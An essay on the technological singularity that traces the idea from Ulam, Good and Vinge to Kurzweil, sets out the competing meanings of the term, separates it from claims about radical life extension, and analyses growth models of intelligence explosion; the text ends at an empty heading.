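# The Singularity as a Period of Accelerating Change: Intelligence Explosion, Its Limits, and Why Immortality Is a Separate Claim

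## What people have meant by the Singularity

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a proposed break or extreme speed-up in human history caused by technology. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) matches and then exceeds people at intellectual work, including the design of machines, so progress becomes too fast for any human to keep up with. Some writers mean a sudden event, some a period of years, some the arrival of a mind greater than the human one, and some a point past which nobody can forecast anything. A few add the hope that people alive today will escape death. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) described it as "an event or phase" that will radically change civilization, and much of the argument over the subject is about which of the two it would be.

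The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value. In y = 1/x, for example, y grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value when x is zero. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density appears infinite and the known laws of physics fail.

### How the word came into use

The earliest usually cited use of "singularity" for human history is in Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation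 in one sentence and did not mention thinking machines. He also did not say who had used the word, although later writers quote it as von Neumann's own.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

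Two terms now in general use describe Good's ideas. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps to build its successor, whether humans still do most of the work or none of it. Good had in mind the extreme case, where humans do none. His argument gives a reason to expect the loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run, since each round could take an afternoon or twenty years.

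The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he forecast that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not ended as of October 2026. Vinge also quoted Good's own forecast that someone would, more probably than not, build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

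Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, which three of the four routes largely depend on. He expected an intellectual runaway to follow, probably faster than any earlier technical revolution and possibly a surprise even to the researchers who set it off. He could offer only an analogy for the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, the rise of humankind among the animals.

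Vinge also thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Vinge (2005) held the same view twelve years later in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, where he said the change that mattered was the development of creativity and intellect greater than those of present-day humans.

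In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) made acceleration central again. He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. His reasoning rests on exponential growth, in which a quantity increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. The quantity therefore has a constant doubling time, T, and after a time t it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Kurzweil's illustration is a lake on which lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than one percent of the surface and goes away for a few weeks. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and when he returns they cover the whole lake.

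Kurzweil held that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. (That figure applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade; smooth doubling gives about 15,000.) The growth would look vertical to people living through it, but he insisted that mathematically it would contain "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the rates would stay finite.

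In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeated his two dates. He expects that by 2029 an AI will pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person, a date he first gave in 1999. He expects the Singularity around 2045, and now describes it as the merging of human brains with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He calls it "this event", whereas in 2005 he used both "event" and "period". But both books describe a transition already under way, and in the later one he expects brain connections in the 2030s and minds extended many millions of times over by 2045.

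Kurzweil reports in the same book that one dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book appeared. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings over the eighteen years to 2023, or one every sixteen months, which agrees with the doubling time he states elsewhere in the book.

### Three schools that do not fit together

By 2007 people were using "the Singularity" for all of these ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supported his work, and gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

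The core claim of the school of accelerating change, for which he named Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart, is that technological change speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future. Because new technology helps produce more technology, change is faster now than five hundred years ago, and was faster then than five thousand years ago. People intuitively expect only about as much change ahead as they have already seen. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive, including AI.

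Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on those brains, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. But the example also shows that the strong claim goes too far, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict who will win.

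The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with better brains would design still better ways to improve brains. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rises to orders of magnitude above the human level before it meets physical limits. The core claim holds whether or not the average exceeds one. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to a total of ten, including itself, and the process would die out.

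Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another but the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which says that such predictions are impossible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than the old trend. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out, because anyone who expects intelligence to rise all the way to physical limits is predicting what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

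He took Vinge's meaning to be the original because Vinge coined the word. Vinge did coin the phrase "technological singularity", which Kurzweil traces to an article by Vinge in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. But Ulam's sentence, which is about acceleration, is 25 years older.

### The wider list, and five separate claims

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature. Besides accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and the prediction horizon, he listed self-improving technology in general and a phase transition to new forms of organisation, as when single cells became animals. He also listed a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both rewards and instability until a crisis comes, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few people if any believe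 in. The remaining meaning is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Yudkowsky had already objected that this is a bare definition, with no premises and nothing that follows from it.

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that writers were just as loose about the scale of a singularity. It might be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy advancing. It might unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Some writers focused on a moment, others on a process or a long trend. Sandberg noted that some critics wanted to drop the term altogether.

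For most purposes five claims are enough:

- Acceleration: technological change is getting faster and will go on getting faster.
- Superintelligence: people or machines will build an intellect far above the human level.
- A sudden break: the decisive change will come at one moment, or within days or months.
- Unpredictability: nobody on this side of the change can say what lies on the other.
- Personal immortality: people now living will be able to avoid death.

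Change can accelerate even if each of the other claims about the Singularity is false. It accelerated without superintelligence for most of the computer age. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar buys has grown exponentially since 1939, yet in 2005 no machine came close to exceeding people in virtually all domains.

It can also hold without a sudden break. The lily pads multiply at the same rate on the last day as on the first, and only an owner who went away is shocked. Someone who stayed on the bank could have watched the lake fill without seeing any sudden change in how the lily pads grew.

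Accelerating change can also be predictable. In the mid-1980s the internet had tens of thousands of nodes, and the number was doubling every year. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so an observer who trusted the trend could have forecast tens of millions of nodes a decade later. Kurzweil cites this as a trend that was available but that few people used. His school's strong claim relies on smooth acceleration to date future events. It was much harder to foresee what people would do with the internet, so the case supports predicting quantities but is little evidence that we can predict how people will live.

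When Kurzweil explained what the Singularity is in *The Singularity Is Near*, he listed machine intelligence, nanorobots and "vastly extended longevity" together, which is how readers came to take them as a single forecast. Yet people still age, even though the cost of sequencing a human genome, a technology that bears directly on the body, has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, by his later count.

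Machines can also seem to overtake humans suddenly without any acceleration in their intelligence. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X and machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. If observers are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence well below their own, so that apparent intelligence rises as e^(a+bt), they will see almost nothing for years, and then machines will seem to leap past them. Their surprise is therefore weak evidence about how machine intelligence actually grew.

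### Four views

People who argue about the Singularity tend to defend one of four positions, or a combination of them.

| View | What its holders assert | What they deny |
|---|---|---|
| Event view | The Singularity is a sudden, datable break, such as a jump from human-level to far superhuman AI in days or months. | That the change will take the form of many fast years with no turning point among them. |
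| Period view | The Singularity is a stretch of years in which change runs much faster than before. | That any single moment will decide the matter. |
| Remoteness view | Superintelligence is possible in principle but far off under the conditions likely to hold. | That it is near, and also that it is impossible. |
| Impossibility view | Nobody can build superintelligence, or the idea of it is incoherent. | That more time, money or computing power would make a difference. |

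The event and period views concern the shape of the change, while the remoteness and impossibility views concern superintelligence, so a person can hold some of them together. Someone who expects decades of very rapid change driven by machines that never become superintelligent holds both the period and impossibility views. A person can also combine the event and remoteness views by expecting a sudden jump that is two centuries away. The event view is hard to combine with the impossibility view, because superintelligence is the usual trigger for the event.

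Kurzweil's 2005 statement belongs with the period view because it refers to finite rates and a "future period", although he also used the word "event". Vinge held the event view in 1993, and he was unusually open about what would prove him wrong. He thought there might never be a Singularity if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines cannot have minds, or if hardware simply fell short. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which would make the computers of the day as much as ten billion times too weak. If the Singularity was not going to happen, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work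 that further gains required. The result would be a golden age, but also an end of progress. Computing power per dollar, which is Kurzweil's measure, had not levelled off by 2023.

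## Why living forever is a separate claim

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the claim that people alive today will be able to escape death. He expects this to happen in three steps, each keeping people alive long enough to benefit from the next.

Kurzweil's case for living forever begins with faster medicine. In an interview with Science Friday, he pointed to AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. People had worked out about 170,000 of these shapes, and in 2022 the program covered 200 million. He expects researchers to use simulated biology to work through one disease after another. In an October 2025 lecture, he forecast that simulated "digital trials" will replace medical trials on people (MIT News, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*).

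The next step is repairing the body. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, a critic who admires Kurzweil, describes it in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. In this scenario, superhuman AI invents advanced nanotechnology (machines that work at the scale of molecules) and uses it to cure cancer, heart disease and finally death.

In the last step, the mind moves into machines by merging with AI, which Kurzweil expects to happen by 2045. He told an audience at MIT that molecule-sized robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to AI. A mind that no longer depended on its body could survive the body's death.

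Kurzweil's nearest date is for longevity escape velocity, the point after which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year they live. In the MIT lecture he put it at "roughly 2032", starting with the people most diligent about their health. Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) reported the same date in June 2026. In his 2024 book he had expected it by 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), so his estimate moved two years later in about sixteen months.

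Escape velocity would not make anyone immortal. As Ynetnews noted, Kurzweil accepts that people would still die from accidents, violence and infections. If ageing stopped completely and everyone had a one in 1,000 chance of dying each year from other causes, people would live another 1,000 years on average, but half would be dead within about 700.

### How escape velocity works

Suppose a person can expect to live R more years, and medical progress adds g years to that each calendar year. Living through a year uses up one year, so after t years the person can expect to live R − (1 − g)t more. The table shows this for R = 30.

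| Gain per calendar year (g) | Years left after 10 years | Time until none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22 | 37.5 years |
| 0.8 | 28 | 150 years |
| 1.2 | 32 | Never, while the gains continue |

Only a gain of 1.2 is above escape velocity, but a steady gain of 0.8 would give this person another 150 years. The formula is a simplification, because a real person who survives a year loses slightly less than a year of life expectancy. The original 30 was an average that included people who died early. TIME reported that Kurzweil puts the current value of g at about a third, or four months of life for every year lived.

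The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, gave a more exact version based on death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine lowers the risk at every age at a rate ρ, the risk at age a in year t is h = h₀e^(βa − ρt), where β is about 0.1. A person gets one year older each calendar year, so their risk grows at the rate β − ρ. If ρ equals β, the risk stays level. If ρ is larger, the risk falls as the person gets older, and their remaining life expectancy rises.

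De Grey therefore needed death rates at all ages to fall by about 10 percent a year. He calculated that if this continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. He thought doctors could start the process by repairing seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that build up with age. Treatments that added 30 percent to healthy life would give the first patients about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop better treatments. His case rests on repair medicine alone and doesn't involve superhuman AI.

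### Acceleration without long life, and the reverse

Technology can accelerate whether or not people live much longer, and people could live much longer whether or not technology in general accelerates.

| | People live radically longer | People do not live radically longer |
|---|---|---|
| Technology accelerates | Kurzweil's forecast: AI speeds up medicine until people reach escape velocity. | Kelly's expectation: superhuman AI speeds up science, but immortality does not follow. |
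| Technology does not accelerate | De Grey's route: doctors repair the damage of ageing, and each treatment buys time for the next. | Medicine goes on improving at its present pace and adds a month or two to life expectancy each year. |

None of these combinations is contradictory. Computers would keep getting cheaper even if biologists proved that nobody can treat ageing. If biologists found a pill that doubled the human lifespan, we would know no more about whether machines can design better machines.

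Kelly accepts much of the argument for the Singularity without accepting that immortality follows from it. In *Thinkism* he wrote that smarter-than-human AI could well emerge by 2045 or long before, and that it would certainly speed up science. But in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* he argued that such an AI would "in no way" ensure immortality, for three reasons. Our selves may not be portable enough to move into machines. People may not find engineered eternal bodies very appealing. And intelligence alone may not be enough to overcome bodily death quickly.

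Kurzweil's conclusion requires several premises besides acceleration. Medicine must be able to treat ageing itself, researchers must be able to test the treatments quickly, and the treatments must reach people who are alive today. If each of these has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is one in eight. Moving the mind into a machine would avoid the need to treat ageing, but only if the mind in the machine would be the same person.

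### Whether medicine can treat ageing

Researchers have slowed ageing in animals. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argued that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, because restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin all extend it, but added that nobody has yet put such treatments into practice in humans. De Grey expected treatments that imitate a restricted diet to add about the same amount of time in long-lived species as in short-lived ones. That would be a much smaller proportion of a human life, which is a reason not to scale the animal results up to people.

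In humans, gains in life expectancy have been slowing. S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago and his colleagues documented this in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century* (*Nature Aging*, 2024). They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), Hong Kong and the United States.

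Olshansky and his colleagues defined "radical" life extension as the twentieth-century pace of about three years per decade, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. That is 0.3 years per year, less than a third of escape velocity. Life expectancy in the longest-living populations rose by an average of six and a half years after 1990, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, or about 0.22 years per year. Improvement slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population in the world, Olshansky and his colleagues expected only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, compared with 3.1 and 1.3 percent in the United States.

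Life expectancy gains have slowed in large part because rich countries have already prevented most early deaths. Preventing a death in infancy adds most of a lifetime, while preventing one at 85 adds a few years. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) compares people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the 1900 and 1938 birth years, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains 37 to 52 percent smaller, and no birth year was forecast to reach an average of 100. In Switzerland, the paper's worked example, children under five accounted for 54 percent of the slowdown.

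*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) disputes that humans are near a ceiling. The study tracked life expectancy in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. Average gains fell sharply after 2005, but they held up much better in the tenth of regions where people live longest. In the 2010s, life expectancy in those regions still rose by 77 days a year for men and 44 for women. Bonnet and colleagues traced the general slowdown mainly to deaths between ages 55 and 74, which looks more like a failure of public health in particular places than a biological limit.

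I find the reply convincing on the narrow question of a ceiling, but it doesn't bring escape velocity any closer.

Even in the leading regions, 77 days is only 0.21 years, well short of Kurzweil's four months, and 44 days is 0.12 years. Death rates between ages 75 and 84 fell by about 1.4 percent a year across all the regions, while de Grey's condition requires 10 percent. With a 1.4 percent annual decline, a person's risk of dying still rises by about 8 percent with each birthday.

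These figures reflect medicine that mostly treats one disease at a time, so they can't rule out a treatment for ageing itself. Olshansky also allows for this, calling the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". But he points out that gains in life expectancy shrank over three decades even as medical advances came at "breakneck speed".

### How fast researchers can test a treatment

The median time to develop a drug in human trials reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). AJMC (2026) reported similar figures for the time from the first human trial to a decision on whether insurers or health services will pay for the drug. The median was 9.3 years in the United States (for 519 drugs), 8.9 in Germany, 9.8 in Switzerland and 11.1 in France. The trials took up more of this time than regulatory review did.

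If a drug takes ten years to get from its first human trials to patients, one that reaches patients in 2032 must have entered trials by about 2022. Kurzweil's date therefore depends on either treatments that are already well advanced or drastically shorter trials. Treatments for ageing are also unusually slow to test, because the most direct way to prove that a drug lengthens life is to wait and see whether the people who take it live longer.

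Kelly's *Thinkism* rejects the idea that a clever enough machine could skip this stage. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers have to get them from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. Simulations can run faster, but someone still has to check them against real cells and bodies.

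AlphaFold is evidence both for and against Kurzweil's digital trials, which would need a reliable simulation of a human being. It predicted the shapes of more than a thousand times as many proteins as people had established by experiment, a huge acceleration of one step in biology. But it learned from those experimental results, and no comparable stock of data exists for whole cells, let alone whole patients. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, points out that biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. Even *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows.

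In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that progress could be much faster. His "basic prediction", which McCarty quotes, is that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He claims that general-purpose tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of progress in biology. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes, he says the same few researchers often discover such tools repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. If so, a large supply of highly skilled AI researchers should produce many more of these discoveries.

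Amodei accepts most of Kelly's obstacles, listing poor data, the speed of the physical world, the complexity of living things and, at a later stage, clinical trials. He is also "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. So the two men disagree mainly about how much of the delay intelligence can remove. Trials can be shorter when a treatment works very well, because a large effect shows up sooner and in fewer patients, but finding side effects that appear only after twenty years will still take that long.

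Even if Amodei is right, it doesn't follow that people would live forever. At the pace of Europe's leading regions in the 2010s, 50 to 100 years of progress would add roughly 10 to 20 years to men's life expectancy and 6 to 12 to women's. If those gains came within 5 to 10 years, they would exceed escape velocity, but only during that period. To go further, researchers would have to keep up the faster pace or find treatments that add more life than today's medicine does.

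### People now alive, and their copies

Whether someone benefits from rejuvenation depends as much on when the treatments arrive as on whether they work. In 2004, de Grey thought that effective rejuvenation was at least 25 years away and could be 100, which would put it between 2029 and 2104. Someone who is 40 in 2026 would be 118 in 2104. He also expected that people who received the first treatments only just in time would live no more than 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, because they would spend many of those years frail. Cost could exclude others, and de Grey warned that restricting access would invite violence.

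Moving a mind into a computer, usually called uploading, raises a different problem, which is that the uploaded mind may not be you. Suppose that a scanner records your brain without harming it and a computer starts running the copy. The copy remembers your childhood and believes that it is you, but you still grow old and die. It is hard to see how the copy has saved you from death. Destroying the original brain during the scan wouldn't obviously help, since the copy would be the same in either case.

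One reply is that a person consists of memories and character, so a person survives in every way that matters if something carries these on. Another is to replace the brain one small part at a time, so that there are never two people to choose between. Kurzweil's picture of people slowly merging with AI is closer to this. But someone could in principle keep the discarded parts and put them back together, and we would again have to ask which one is you. Faster computers might make uploading possible without settling whether the person survives it.

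Some experts also doubt the technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the magazine's special report on the Singularity, described the views of the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. All three were confident that a machine will one day be conscious, but they were less hopeful that uploading would let people avoid death, especially people now alive.

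### The rapture of the nerds

Critics have long mocked the Singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", or of the geeks. The Rapture is the Christian belief that when Jesus returns, he will lift believers into heaven before they die. Kelly thinks the two stories are very similar because both promise a single event in the near future that brings repaired bodies, great wisdom and eternal life.

The criticism is partly about motives. *Waiting for the Rapture* observed that believers predict fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short" that they can hope to benefit themselves. Kurzweil, who will turn 97 in 2045, reportedly takes 80 pills a day to improve his chances of living long enough. People who badly want something to happen in their lifetime are likely to resolve uncertainties in its favour. This is a good reason to be wary of Kurzweil's dates for medicine, which depend heavily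 on his own judgement of how quickly biology will follow computing.

The hope of living forever may give someone a motive to believe in the singularity, but that motive is not evidence that the belief is false. Anyone can check the record of falling prices for computing power. The hope of eternal life also doesn't explain why others reached similar conclusions. Vernor Vinge, for example, expected superhuman intelligence to end the human era, a prospect unlikely to comfort someone afraid of dying.

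*Waiting for the Rapture* treats the Singularity and immortality as separate claims. It dismisses Kurzweil's promise of indefinite life largely by saying that "we all know it's wrong", which is a weak argument. But it acknowledges that some versions of the Singularity leave out everlasting life, and it predicts that computers will become "stupendously powerful" and begin to fuse with biology.

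## How growth can speed up without reaching a single decisive moment

Critics who compare the Singularity to the Rapture are objecting to a single, sudden event. Whether accelerating technology would lead to one depends on how much faster progress gets as technology improves. Researchers often describe this with a short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p (which many papers call r) sets how strongly the speed depends on the level. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p.

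If p is below 0, progress slows as the level rises. If p is 0, the level doesn't affect the rate of progress, and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, A gains more each year than the year before, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

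Suppose that p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which gives these levels:

| Time (t) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (A) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave a reason why p might jump from 1 to 2. He assumed that each equal addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V², the equation in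 the example.

An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough for a singularity, though a later one. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that if p = 1 + 1/n, and k and the starting level are both 1, A becomes infinite at t = n. When p is 1.01, that happens at t = 100. At t = 5, A would be about 169, compared with 148 for a true exponential, a difference too small to detect reliably in rough data. Sandberg similarly found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models he surveyed.

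### An exponential has no special moment

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that exponential growth alone can't produce a singular point. Like Kurzweil's lily pads, a savings account that pays 1 percent a year grows at the same rate throughout, and nobody expects it to explode. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold in roughly fifty years, but Felten thought even this had affected society only gradually.

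An exponential curve has no knee, because the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on where the chart ends. Kurzweil wrote in 2005, in the chapter that The Kurzweil Library reproduces, that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which an exponential trend soon becomes explosive. But if you plot 2^t from t = 0 to t = 10, the line seems to turn upwards at around 7. If you extend the chart to t = 20, the line looks flat at 7 and seems to turn upwards at around 17.

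A literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that. He added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under the post, noting that the human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, and later by 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential for a very long time, whatever eventually happens to it.

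### Why the equations fail before they reach infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes A will become infinite. They expect something the equation leaves out to limit growth first. Exponential growth usually ends this way too. Bacteria, for example, run out of food, and their growth curve flattens into an S. The equation can still explain most of what happened if it fits while A rises by several orders of magnitude, even if it fits only for a short time.

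The best-known failed forecast is Heinz von Foerster's, who derived an equation from past population growth in which the number of people becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, the exact day was mostly a joke. In October 2026, five weeks before that date, the world has a little over eight billion people. Even with unlimited food and space, the forecast could not have come true, because children have to grow up before they can have children. A population can only multiply so much in one generation, and von Foerster's equation didn't include that limit.

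### Faster than exponential but never infinite

With dA/dt = kA^p, anything faster than an exponential ends in a singularity. Ord showed that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaced kA^p with f(A), which can be any function of the level, and worked out how long A would take to reach infinity. When the level is A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times gives the total:

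t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If t* is finite, A becomes infinite at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise A would stop growing. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 1, which agrees with the worked example. For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach any level is the logarithm of that level. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, A never becomes infinite.

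The equation dA/dt = A log A lies between these two cases. Its proportional growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so A eventually exceeds every exponential. But the time needed to reach a given level grows as the logarithm of that level's logarithm, which increases extremely slowly but without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and 27 million billion at t = 4. Under dA/dt = A², it would have become infinite at t = 0.5.

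Moravec had tried a nearly identical function in 2003 and found that squaring the logarithm was enough to make the singularity reappear. Ord reports that Kurzweil, in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that year, thought the version without a singularity was more plausible. Kurzweil believed he could already see double-exponential growth in historical data, and he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

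Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows, because they learn from one another's work. Ord considers this possible but thinks that smooth models leave only a narrow range between exponential and singular growth. If ideas became a little harder to find, growth could easily fall out of that range.

A rising growth rate does not by itself show that a singularity is coming, though people could easily read the data that way. Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date.

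### Rounds of improvement

In the equations so far, A grows smoothly, but AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers, whether human or artificial, have to design and train a system before they can use it to build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, and the volume rises in steps. Those steps are usually too short to hear, so a smooth equation describes them well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

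If A rises by f(A) in each round, the smooth equation becomes:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Whatever f is, A stays finite after any finite number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A² again and a starting level of 1, the next five levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very quickly, but if each round takes one unit of time, it is only 2 at t = 1, when the smooth version becomes infinite.

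For A to become infinite at a finite date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before that date. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time, by analogy with the time between parents and children. His theorem is that A has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The improvements in all the rounds add up to infinity.

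If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements can't add up to infinity. If the improvements have a finite total, A never rises above it, however many rounds there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the improvements don't, infinitely many rounds happen by a finite date, and A passes every level by then.

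Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They keep getting shorter, but their total still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter. The total is then finite, about 100.6, and A becomes infinite at that time even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

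Doubling times are therefore the wrong way to look for a singularity. If every round takes a year but the gains get larger each time, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while A remains finite. Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite arose only in a narrow range of cases in the smooth models, but it is the normal result of accelerating improvement once rounds have a minimum length.

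### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

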